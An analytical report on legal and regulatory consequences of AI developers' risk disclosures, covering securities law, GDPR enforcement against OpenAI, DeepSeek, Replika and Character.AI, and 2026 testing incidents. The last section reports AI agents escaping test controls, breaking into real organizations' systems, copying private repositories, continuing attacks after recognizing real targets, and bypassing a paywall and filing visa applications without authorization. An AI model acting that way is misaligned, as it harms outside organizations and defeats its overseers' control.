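Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who closely reviews AI developers' documents, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company held back. He says it mentioned existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised" inside the company. Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Weeks before the filing, an Anthropic researcher put the odds of extinction above 10 percent, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

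Mowshowitz has a point about tone, but it would be a weak basis for a lawsuit. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts that undercut it. But Amodei's estimate was already public and Anthropic used the word "existential", so an investor would find it hard to claim that the company hid the danger.

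The same warnings could help other plaintiffs. Anthropic told investors that it might face claims for failing to warn people about its products, and an injured user could quote the prospectus in such a claim. Chakravorti found that Anthropic had anticipated this too, cautioning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company also warned that its views on safety might bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic published these admissions anyway because omitting them from such a large offering would have been far riskier.

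Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company then sold 980 million at $83. Each dollar the shares fell below the offer price could in theory add as much as $980 million to section 11 damages. Even a small fraction of that amount in damages for misleading investors would far exceed SB 53's $1 million fines.

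No shareholder suit over the offering appears to have been filed by early December 2026, but this is weak evidence that the warnings worked, because the shares had been trading for only about two weeks. Fortune reported in December that they fell below the offer price within a week of the listing but were about 45 percent above it by December 4. At that price, anyone who still held shares bought in the offering had no loss to claim. Investors normally have one year after discovering a misstatement to bring a section 11 claim, but no more than three years after the offering. They must also trace their shares to the registration statement, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). Tracing becomes difficult once employees and early investors start selling unregistered shares into the same market.

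The prospectus is also poor evidence that Anthropic is more open than its rivals. Semafor reported in September that lawyers were working on a listing for OpenAI as well. OpenAI would face the same liability if it went public, but a developer that stays private doesn't have to publish a prospectus.

### SolarWinds and its security statement

A system card isn't part of a securities filing, but investors can still use it. The closest example is *SEC v. SolarWinds*, which concerned a page on a software company's website.

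SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. Hackers working for Russian intelligence hid malicious code in its updates, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded it before SolarWinds disclosed the attack in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its head of information security, Timothy Brown.

In a "Security Statement" published for its customers, SolarWinds said it used strong passwords, limited access to sensitive systems, and followed secure methods of developing software. The SEC compared these claims with what employees had written to each other. An engineer warned in 2018 that the setup for remote access was "not very secure", and in a presentation that year Brown described the company's critical assets as very vulnerable. Employees also recorded widespread problems with passwords and administrator rights.

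In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claims over the Security Statement proceed. He found that the SEC had plausibly alleged that the statements about passwords and access controls were false. The Security Statement could support a fraud claim even though SolarWinds had written it for customers, because investors could read it too. He dismissed claims over blog posts and podcasts in which the company had praised its security in general terms.

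The judge also rejected the SEC's challenge to SolarWinds' risk factors. The company had warned investors in stark terms that hackers could break into its systems, and he didn't think it had to list every weakness it knew about. He reasoned that too much detail could help attackers or mislead investors about risks the company described less fully. The ruling leaves AI developers some room to withhold technical details that would help people misuse their models, as long as the general warning is honest. But it is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's decisions, and a stark warning may not excuse a developer for leaving out an incident.

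The SEC dropped what remained of the case in November 2025. It said it was exercising its discretion and the dismissal didn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The judge never ruled on whether SolarWinds had committed fraud, and his 2024 decision doesn't bind other courts. Shareholders had separately obtained a $26 million settlement.

Security professionals filed briefs supporting SolarWinds, arguing that employees would stop writing down problems if the SEC could quote their notes in a fraud case. That worry is reasonable and also applies to AI safety teams. But the notes became a legal problem only because they contradicted specific claims the company had published. SolarWinds could have avoided the conflict by correcting its web page. A company could also avoid it by discouraging candid notes, which would cost less than fixing its security but be much worse for its customers.

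The SEC also pursued four companies that the same hackers had breached. In October 2024 Unisys, a technology services company, agreed to pay $4 million. According to the SEC, it had described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk although it knew of two intrusions in which hackers had taken gigabytes of its data. Two of the five commissioners dissented from these settlements, accusing the agency of second-guessing companies.

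The SEC has brought its early AI cases over exaggerated claims about AI's abilities, rather than over disclosures of its risks. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI.

### Do early warnings attract shareholder suits?

Accounting researchers have studied this question for decades, mostly by looking at companies about to report bad earnings. Some of these companies warn investors early, and others wait for the scheduled announcement.

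In *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosures* (1994), Jennifer Francis, Donna Philbrick and Katherine Schipper found that many companies had warned investors early and were sued anyway. Early results like this suggested that warnings don't help, but such comparisons can mislead because companies may warn investors when they expect to be sued. A company whose earnings have collapsed knows that its stock will fall and that shareholders may sue, so it has an unusually strong reason to warn early. A company with slightly disappointing earnings has less to fear and may say nothing. Warnings and lawsuits would then occur together even if each warning made a lawsuit less likely.

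Laura Field, Michelle Lowry and Susan Shu tried to separate the two effects in *Does Disclosure Deter or Trigger Litigation?* (2005). They compared several dozen companies that shareholders had sued in the late 1990s with similar companies that weren't sued. They jointly estimated how the risk of a lawsuit affected a company's decision to warn and how the warning affected the chance of a lawsuit. Companies at greater risk were more likely to warn. After accounting for this, the researchers found no evidence that disclosure triggered lawsuits and some evidence that it deterred certain types.

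The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction. The method also requires a factor that affects one side of the relationship without directly affecting the other, and researchers can always dispute whether a given factor qualifies. Later work mostly supports the result. Dain Donelson and colleagues, in *The Timeliness of Bad Earnings News and Litigation Risk* (2012), measured how early bad news reached the market through any channel and found that companies whose bad news came out sooner were less likely to be sued.

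Earlier disclosure can reduce damages because investors buy fewer shares at an inflated price. Suppose a company's silence inflates its share price by $2, and investors buy 10 million shares a month and hold them. If the company admits the problem after one month, those buyers have lost $20 million; after six months, they have lost $120 million. An early announcement still lowers the share price and may bring a lawsuit within days, but the claim covers only investors who bought while the company was hiding the problem. In *Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits* (1997), Douglas Skinner found that earlier disclosure was associated with smaller settlements.

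*Litigation Risk, Strategic Disclosure and the Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings* (2012), by Kathleen Hanley and Gerard Hoberg, is more relevant to Anthropic because it covers initial public offerings. Hanley and Hoberg analyzed how companies revised the text of their prospectuses before selling shares. Companies with stronger disclosure faced fewer lawsuits of every type in the study. Selling shares cheaply also helped, but only against section 11 suits.

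Courts may favor long risk disclosures as well as candid ones. Richard Cazier, Jeff McMullin and John Treu found in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2021) that courts were less likely to fault risk factor disclosures that were longer and more standardized. This could lead a developer to bury one serious warning among hundreds of routine ones, which would help protect it from shareholder lawsuits without telling shareholders much.

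A company must report terrible earnings within weeks, so an early warning changes only the timing. Early disclosure looks much less attractive to an AI developer, which can often keep a terrible test result or an unnoticed incident secret. The research on earnings therefore applies best to incidents that will probably become public anyway, such as a model breaking into another company's systems.

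Being sued also seems to make companies disclose less. In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (2009), Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk examined 827 shareholder suits over disclosure and found that companies provided less information afterward. The companies' managers apparently concluded that they had said too much, even though the better evidence suggests that early warnings don't cause lawsuits.

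## Data protection: breach notices, documentation and fines

Companies that handle Europeans' personal data have much less choice about what to disclose. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires them to report certain incidents, explain to people how they use personal data, and keep written proof that they follow the rules. Failing to keep a required document is often itself a violation of the GDPR, whereas a developer that never wrote anything down has nothing to hand over in an American lawsuit.

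### What companies have to reveal

Article 33 covers personal data breaches, which are security failures that expose, alter or destroy people's data. A company must notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of learning about the breach. It can skip the notice only if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The notice must describe what happened, roughly how many people it affected, the likely consequences and the company's response. The company can add missing details later. It must also record every breach, including those it didn't need to report. If the risk to people is high, Article 34 normally requires the company to tell them as well.

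Article 33 applies to personal data breaches, such as a bug that shows one user's conversations to another. It applies to few of the findings in a system card, because most of them, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice, don't involve a breach.

Before starting any high-risk use of personal data, a company also has to write an impact assessment under Article 35. In it, the company describes the planned use, considers whether it is necessary, and sets out the risks and safeguards. The company doesn't have to publish the assessment, but the authority can demand to see it.

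Articles 13 and 14 require companies to tell people what data they use, why, and on what legal basis. The six possible legal bases include consent, a contract and the company's "legitimate interests". Article 14 covers people whose data the company got from another source. For an AI developer, that can include anyone named on a web page in its training data, even if they have never used a chatbot.

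### How regulators set fines

Article 83 of the GDPR sets two maximum fines. The limit is €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violations such as failing to report a breach. It rises to €20 million or 4 percent for violating the regulation's basic principles or disobeying an authority's order.

Authorities choose an amount below the maximum by considering the 11 factors in Article 83(2), which include the seriousness of the violation, whether the company was negligent, and how well it cooperated. They also consider how they learned of the violation. CEDPO, a confederation of data protection officers' associations, lists three possibilities in its *Summary of EDPB Draft Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines*: a complaint, an investigation, or information from the company itself.

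Breach notices don't normally reduce a fine. In *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, says a company can get credit for reporting a violation on its own initiative before the authority knows about it. If the law already required the report, as Article 33 does, the authority should treat it as neutral. The Board treats ordinary cooperation the same way, because that is also a legal duty.

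Reporting a breach on time does not reduce a company's fine, but failing to report it can bring a separate one. To earn credit, the company would have to volunteer information that no rule required it to report, such as its discovery that it had no legal basis for using some of its data.

Authorities have sometimes been more generous. In 2020, before the Board adopted these guidelines, the UK's data protection regulator fined British Airways over a cyberattack that exposed the data of about 400,000 customers. The regulator started with a fine of £30 million and reduced it by 20 percent for several mitigating factors, including the airline's promptness in telling customers and officials. It then cut another £4 million because of the pandemic.

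Fines for late notices have been fairly small. Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 in December 2020 for reporting a bug late and documenting it poorly. The Dutch authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for sending a notice 22 days late.

A company that promptly reports a breach can still be penalized for the underlying problem. In September 2018 Facebook reported a breach that affected about 29 million accounts worldwide. The Irish authority investigated and in December 2024 fined its parent company, Meta, €251 million. Of that, €240 million was for failing to build adequate data protection into its systems, and €11 million was for an incomplete notice and poor records. Facebook could hardly have kept a breach of that size secret, but these figures might lead a company with a smaller breach not to report it.

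Under Germany's data protection act, officials can't use a breach notice to fine the company that sent it unless the company agrees. The GDPR has no such rule.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

The longest-running European case against an AI developer began with the ChatGPT bug that the FTC later asked about. On March 20, 2023, the bug showed some users' chat titles to strangers. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2 percent of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window, including 440 people in Italy. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day and notified the Irish authority on March 23. On March 24, it published an account of the bug and emailed the users who might have been affected.

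Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened its inquiry because of press reports. On March 30 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reported that OpenAI had promised to make its privacy policy more visible and to give Europeans a form to opt out of having their data used in training.

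OpenAI's openness probably didn't start the case. Users had seen strangers' chat titles, and the press reported this before OpenAI confirmed it. The company's account did make the incident look worse by revealing that payment details were involved. But the bug soon became a minor part of the inquiry. The emergency order already raised questions about the legal basis for training, the information OpenAI gave people, the lack of age checks, and ChatGPT's false statements about real people.

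In December 2024, the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, about 1.58 percent of the company's 2023 turnover. The decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante Privacy, 2024), divides the fine among five violations.

| Violation | Fine | Disclosure or silence? |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting the breach to Italy | €320,000 | Silence toward Italy, although OpenAI had told Ireland and its users |
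| No documented legal basis for training when ChatGPT launched | Part of €9 million | Missing paperwork; OpenAI's own dated drafts confirmed the gap |
| Inadequate information about the use of personal data | Part of €9 million | Silence toward users and the wider public |
| No age checks | Part of €9 million | Neither; the problem was the product's design |
| Not running an information campaign as ordered | €5.68 million | Too little disclosure, without the Garante's approval |

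On the breach notice, OpenAI said it had assumed the Irish authority would pass the information on. OpenAI was setting up an Irish subsidiary at the time and formally created it a few days after the breach. The Garante replied that OpenAI had no base in the EU on March 20, so it had to notify the authority of every country where the breach had affected users.

In its formal charges, the Garante also treated OpenAI's emails to users as an admission that the breach was high-risk, because the law requires such emails only when the risk is high. OpenAI answered that it had considered the risk low and had sent them voluntarily. If regulators commonly reasoned this way, companies would have a good reason not to notify users unless the law required it. But the Garante didn't repeat the argument in its findings. It rated the violation as minor, partly because OpenAI had at least notified *an* authority,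 and the €320,000 fine was about 1.7 percent of the maximum.

OpenAI's documents hurt it more on the question of legal basis. ChatGPT launched on November 30, 2022, but the impact assessment that OpenAI gave the Garante had a first draft dated February 24, 2023. OpenAI also submitted an undated assessment of its legitimate interests, which it later said it had first drafted by the same day. Those dates showed that the paperwork came almost three months after the launch. Withholding the documents wouldn't have helped, because the GDPR requires the company to prove that it complied.

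The finding about information for the public matters most to developers that publish system cards. OpenAI argued that it had been explaining its work since 2016 in more than 170 posts, research papers and other documents, including model cards for GPT-2 and GPT-3 that described training on public internet data. The Garante accepted that the material was technically valuable but saw no reason why ordinary people would look for it, especially people who had never used ChatGPT. The privacy policy, where people might have looked, was available only in English and didn't explain the training. The Garante didn't hold the research papers against OpenAI, but it gave the company no credit for them.

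OpenAI's terms required users aged 13 to 17 to have a parent's permission, but OpenAI did not check this at sign-up. The terms gave the Garante a convenient standard to apply, though a company with no age rule would hardly have looked better to a regulator worried about children.

OpenAI's fine over the information campaign was almost 18 times its fine over the breach notice. The Garante had ordered a campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet as a condition of lifting the block, with content agreed in advance. OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, bought space in two newspapers and put up a web page without first getting the Garante's agreement. It later called this a misunderstanding.

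The Garante did not decide the accusation about the accuracy of ChatGPT's output. Because the problem was continuing, it passed the matter to the Irish authority. OpenAI had warned users in a pop-up that ChatGPT could be wrong, but a European task force had concluded that such warnings, though useful, don't excuse a company from trying to make its output accurate.

### Why the fine didn't survive

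OpenAI could have settled for half the amount but went to court. In March 2025 a judge in Rome suspended the fine on the condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision.

The judge ruled that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case. A company with a main base in the EU normally deals with one lead authority, a system known as the one-stop shop. The Irish authority had recognized OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's main EU base from February 15, 2024, nine months before the Garante decided the case. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before February 15. The judge held that any unfinished case had to move to Ireland, and noted that other national authorities had already sent their OpenAI files there.

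The judge did not consider OpenAI's nine other arguments, including one about the breach notice, so no court has decided whether notifying Ireland was enough. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) describes an analysis in which the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stressed this point. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Garante had removed the decision from its website before the ruling.

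OpenAI avoided the fine because of where and when it opened an office, not because of how much it had disclosed. The Irish authority, which has also investigated the chatbot Grok, can still examine the accusations the Garante passed on.

### Companies that told the Garante less

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is a useful comparison because it was open with researchers but not with officials. In January 2025 it released its R1 model for anyone to download, along with a technical paper. Its chatbot app attracted millions of downloads within days (Garante Privacy, 2026). On January 28 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the two companies behind the app what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The Garante called this answer completely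 insufficient, and on January 30 it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

OpenAI's earlier disclosures had not earned it gentler treatment at that stage. The Garante sent DeepSeek questions before issuing its order, whereas OpenAI received its first questions five days after the block. Openness seems to have mattered more afterward, because OpenAI negotiated and got ChatGPT back online within weeks. DeepSeek's experience in South Korea suggests the same. It suspended new downloads there in February 2025, admitted that it had neglected local privacy law, and returned to the app stores about two months later.

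Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, had published much less about its models than OpenAI. The Garante blocked Replika in February 2023 after press reports and its own tests suggested risks to children. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for failing to identify a legal basis in time, having an inadequate privacy policy, and having no age checks. These grounds were nearly the same as three of those against OpenAI.

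The two amounts were similar as shares of the legal maximum. Luka's fine was 25 percent of the €20 million maximum for a company of its size. OpenAI's maximum was 4 percent of its turnover, or about €38 million, and its €9 million fine for those three violations was about 24 percent of that. OpenAI's 170 publications don't appear to have made its fine much larger or smaller, though two cases can't prove much and the Garante also weighed other factors.

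In July 2026 the Garante gave a third company, Character.AI's developer, a smaller fine of €158,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. The regulator found gaps in the company's privacy information and in its protection of minors. The company had also been late to write its impact assessment and appoint an EU representative.

The Garante opened its case against Character.AI on its own initiative, as it had with OpenAI. All four companies offered popular chatbots to the public, which is a simpler explanation for the Garante's interest than anything they disclosed or hid.

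### Do companies that report breaches fare better?

Very few breach notices lead to a fine. The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 363 notices a day across Europe in the year to January 2025, or about 132,000. Another law firm's database, the CMS one, listed roughly 2,200 GDPR fines for violations of every kind between 2018 and March 2025, or a little over 300 a year. Even if all of those fines had followed breach notices, only about one notice in 400 would have led to a fine. Some authorities don't publish all their fines, so the real number of fines is higher, but the risk of a fine from an ordinary notice is still small.

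These figures can't show whether hiding a breach is safer than reporting it. That would require comparing breaches that companies reported with similar ones that authorities discovered. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of reporting on fines. Doing so would be difficult because breaches that authorities never find are missing from the data, just like unreported AI incidents.

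The closest evidence comes from the stock market. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, 2018) compares attacks that American companies disclosed with attacks they withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7 percent in the month a company disclosed an attack and by about 3.6 percent in the month outsiders revealed a withheld one. Investors may have been punishing the concealment, but the paper also finds signs that managers withheld the more severe attacks, which would have hurt share prices more in any case.

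The best evidence on lawsuits comes from *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (2014). Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti examined more than 230 US federal lawsuits filed between 2000 and 2010 to learn why some disclosed breaches led to lawsuits and others didn't. The odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times greater when people had suffered financial harm, and six times lower when the company had offered free credit monitoring, which alerts people if someone borrows money in their name. For example, if 6 percent of companies that offered no monitoring were sued, about 1 percent of otherwise similar companies that offered it would be.

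Every breach in this comparison was public, so the study can't show whether the companies would have done better by staying silent. It does suggest that a company can reduce the legal risk of a disclosure by also helping the people affected. But companies that pay for monitoring may differ in other ways, such as apologizing sooner or losing less sensitive data, and those differences could explain part of the lower risk.

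## The 2026 testing incidents: four developers, different disclosures, different scrutiny

After an accident at a testing firm in 2026, four developers learned at about the same time that their models had broken into real organizations during the firm's tests. The quickest told the public after six days and the slowest after about seven weeks. These differences allow something close to the comparison that data breach researchers lack, between companies that report an incident and companies that keep quiet about one.

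### One flaw at one testing firm

Developers hire Irregular, a security company, to measure how well their models can hack. In a typical exercise, a model must break into a fictional company and find hidden information. The models weren't supposed to have internet access, but in some tests they did, and they reached the systems of real organizations. Irregular said in September that the incidents at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all came from the same problem and that it had notified the "relevant labs" in late July, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

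All four developers had incidents with the same cause. All apparently knew about them by the end of July, and each could decide when to announce its own.

| Developer | Outside organizations reached | When it learned | When and how it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three | July 24, from a search of its own records | July 30, in a long post on its website |
| OpenAI | At least one | By late July, on Irregular's account | By August 7, blaming a misconfigured test environment |
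| Meta | One | By late July, on Irregular's account | August 5, blaming an error by its testing partner |
| Google | Three | By late July, on Irregular's account | September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it |

Anthropic says that a search of its own test records revealed that the test machines could reach the internet, and that Irregular hadn't known this before. Irregular's statement could suggest instead that Irregular discovered the problem and warned its customers. According to Anthropic, it began the search on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It identified three incidents on July 24 and told Irregular and the three organizations on July 27.

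If Anthropic is right, it looked only because OpenAI had published, and Irregular was able to warn the other developers only because Anthropic had looked. A count of investigations does not capture this large public benefit of the two disclosures.

Anthropic could probably have kept its incidents quiet for a while, since the two organizations it had managed to reach by July 30 hadn't noticed the intrusions. On August 7, a reporter asked Irregular whether any other clients were affected, and a spokesperson said the company couldn't "go into further details" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular later said it had already notified every affected developer by then. Google's name stayed out of the news for another six weeks, which suggests how long Anthropic's incidents might have stayed quiet.

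Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the affected organizations and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests. But Fischer and Presta note in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that Google told the public only when a newspaper asked for comment.

Meta announced its incident early, but two rivals had already made similar announcements. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) dates Meta's announcement to August 5, and *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reports that Meta blamed its evaluation partner. *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) presents the incident as the latest in a series. The third company to disclose an incident probably attracts less attention than the first, even if only a few days separate them.

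The staggered announcements also made the accident look worse. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that people took it for several separate breakouts that showed what AI models can do, when it largely reflected one supplier's test environment. Anthropic and OpenAI had to explain themselves before outsiders knew how widespread the problem was.

### Other incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

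The comparison would be much cleaner if these had been the only incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed others, and some were more serious.

According to Anthropic, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a closed test environment, whereas Claude had used an internet connection left open by mistake. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 700 OpenAI agents escaped the company's controls, reached 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories. On October 1, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organizations that its agents might have accessed their systems.

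OpenAI was fairly open about the Hugging Face incident. It published a technical report, told European regulators and let METR, an independent evaluation group, investigate. It did much worse in Australia, where one of its agents breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and admitted that it should have shared its early findings instead of finishing its own investigation first.

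OpenAI published quickly about one incident but was slow to notify the victim of another, and officials were reacting to both by the autumn. It therefore can't serve as an example of either openness or secrecy in this comparison.

Anthropic's additional incidents were milder but involved governments. One of its models submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). A State Department official said that the agency had processed none of them and that the model hadn't compromised the agency's systems. On October 25, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had bypassed a paywall without human authorization to collect voter counts for the state of Georgia, Almazora reported. The counts were public, aggregate figures.

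The developers also published very different amounts of detail about the Irregular incidents. Anthropic admitted that one of its older models kept attacking after identifying its target as real, and that a model had reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It also reported that its newest model stopped once it identified where it was. Google's models stopped as soon as they detected that they had accessed real companies, according to Sabin. Google's incidents may well have been milder, but outsiders have much less information to judge them by. Officials trying to rank the incidents by severity had to rely mostly on what the developers chose to tell them, so a candid account could make an incident look more severe than a brief account would.

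### What officials did next

The official steps that followed mostly targeted OpenAI, and then Anthropic. "Not public" in this table means that no official or news report has identified the company as a target of that step, though it may have been one.

| Date (2026) | Official step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 28 | Florida asks a court for a temporary injunction | Yes | No | No | No |
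| September 30 | FTC confirms that it is investigating AI companies | Named | Named | Not public | Not public |
| September 30 | California serves a subpoena | Yes | No | No | No |
| By October 9 | EU's AI Office sends information requests | Yes | Yes | Not public | Not public |
| October 9 | White House tells AI companies to report incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| October 14 | FTC demands documents | Yes | Yes | No | No |
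| October 14 | Eight states sue | Yes | No | No | No |
| October 26 | FTC demands testimony | Not public | Yes | Not public | Not public |
| November 16 | California sues | Yes | No | No | No |
| December | AI Office prepares formal cases | Yes | Yes | Not public | Not public |

Most of the state actions against OpenAI described in the consumer protection section also cover its chatbot's effects on children or its marketing, so they would be poor evidence of how officials respond to testing incidents alone. Florida's request for an injunction, made in the lawsuit it had filed in June, is better evidence. Florida cited a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential security incidents, some of them not yet public. The state therefore used information that had reached the press before the companies had published all of it.

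### The FTC's investigation

The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI's July 21 disclosure about Hugging Face. The public didn't know about any of the incidents described above when the inquiry began, so the developers' reports of them can't have prompted it.

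The reports almost certainly influenced the FTC's inquiry later, since its October 14 document demands covered security incidents. But the demands also covered marketing materials and privacy policies, which the agency would probably not have requested if it had been reacting only to the summer's disclosures. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" with the agency, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

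Neither consumer protection law nor hacking law seems well suited to an AI model breaking into a company. The main federal hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, and Fischer and Presta point out that it's hard to identify such a person when an AI system acts by itself. The FTC, which doesn't have to prove intent, could instead ask whether the companies had described their safeguards accurately, and every incident report would then be relevant evidence.

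The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on the day the company's plans for its stock offering became public. Curi wrote that the government's focus on Anthropic seemed to confirm the company's fear of disproportionate scrutiny. But an FTC spokesperson told Curi that individuals at other AI companies had also received demands to testify. The spokesperson did not name them, and the agency had confirmed only the demands to Anthropic. The demands are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was singled out for scrutiny, although the public confirmation did single it out for bad publicity.

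### Europe's information requests

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, days after Anthropic's announcement. Its inquiries are a useful comparison with the American ones because European officials are not involved in the Trump administration's disputes with AI companies.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on outside organizations. According to an account relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests cover the security of the companies' systems, outside evaluation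 of their models, and how they monitor the models' use.

The AI Office's response suggests that voluntary disclosure doesn't satisfy a regulator who wants different information. OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to write about and for whom. The AI Office wanted to know, among other things, whether the companies ran their models in environments the models couldn't break out of, and a blog post written for researchers and customers may not answer that. The response is weaker evidence that the companies were penalized for cooperating, because a company that had provided nothing would have left the office with even more questions.

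OpenAI's report to the office about Hugging Face is more troubling for supporters of disclosure. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but it's debatable whether this one qualified. It caused no deaths or injuries and didn't disrupt critical infrastructure. The Commission has said cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance isn't binding. OpenAI then faced an investigation of an incident it may not have had to report. Silence wouldn't have helped it much, though, because Hugging Face told the public itself.

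The requests didn't result from Anthropic's October report on government websites. Faisal dates them to October 14, when the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, announced them in Dublin, but she had already spoken about them on October 9, the day the report came out. According to Constantin, the case against Anthropic concerns the three organizations that its models reached in Irregular's tests.

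By early December the AI Office was preparing formal cases against both companies. Faisal, citing a Bloomberg report of December 4, writes that proceedings could open that month or in January. Breaking the rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office hadn't made a final decision, and it may not have jurisdiction, because the AI Act exempts research, development and testing done before a model goes on the market. Commission officials argue that the exemption no longer applies once an escaped agent affects people outside the lab, such as Hugging Face's European users.

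If a court rejected that argument, the companies would owe nothing for the testing incidents, but they would still have spent months answering questions. If the court accepted it, the same rule would apply to Google and Meta, because their models also reached outside organizations.

### The White House's reporting mandate

The Super Intelligence Force described its reporting mandate as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The announcement somewhat embarrassed Anthropic because, according to Curi, the task force called the company's use of government systems "fraudulent". But the mandate probably helped Anthropic against rivals that had disclosed less, because it required them to report, as Anthropic had just done.

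The task force's warning about "delayed notification" could apply to Anthropic too. The company told the State Department about the visa applications on October 8, at least five weeks after the last of them and about five months after the first. A company can't report an incident before finding it, so a fair rule would measure the delay from discovery. If officials instead measure it from the incident, they could penalize a developer for what it finds when it searches its old records.

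The mandate included no penalties. Stan reported that the task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting on October 15. The task force assigned Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of its vice chairs, to build a reporting system. State laws don't fill the gap, because no incident so far has clearly met their narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

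### Did Google and Meta face the same demands?

There is no public evidence that either company received a document demand from the FTC or an information request from the AI Office over these incidents. The evidence that neither received one of the FTC's October 14 demands is quite good, since Curi reported that OpenAI was the only company besides Anthropic to receive one that month. But the FTC has said that more organizations will receive demands later, and some of the people it has asked to testify could work for Google or Meta.

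The European evidence is weaker. Virkkunen said on October 9 that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but didn't name them. Euronews identified two. Virkkunen's description could easily include Google, whose Gemini models compete with those from OpenAI and Anthropic. The December report that formal cases are being prepared mentions only OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that Google either received no request or gave answers the office found more satisfactory.

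Regulators don't normally announce every request they send, and a company that discloses less about its models' risks may also disclose less about being investigated. Anthropic had to describe the FTC's demand in its prospectus because it was about to sell shares. Google's parent and Meta are already publicly traded, but they are so large that a document demand might not be material to their investors.

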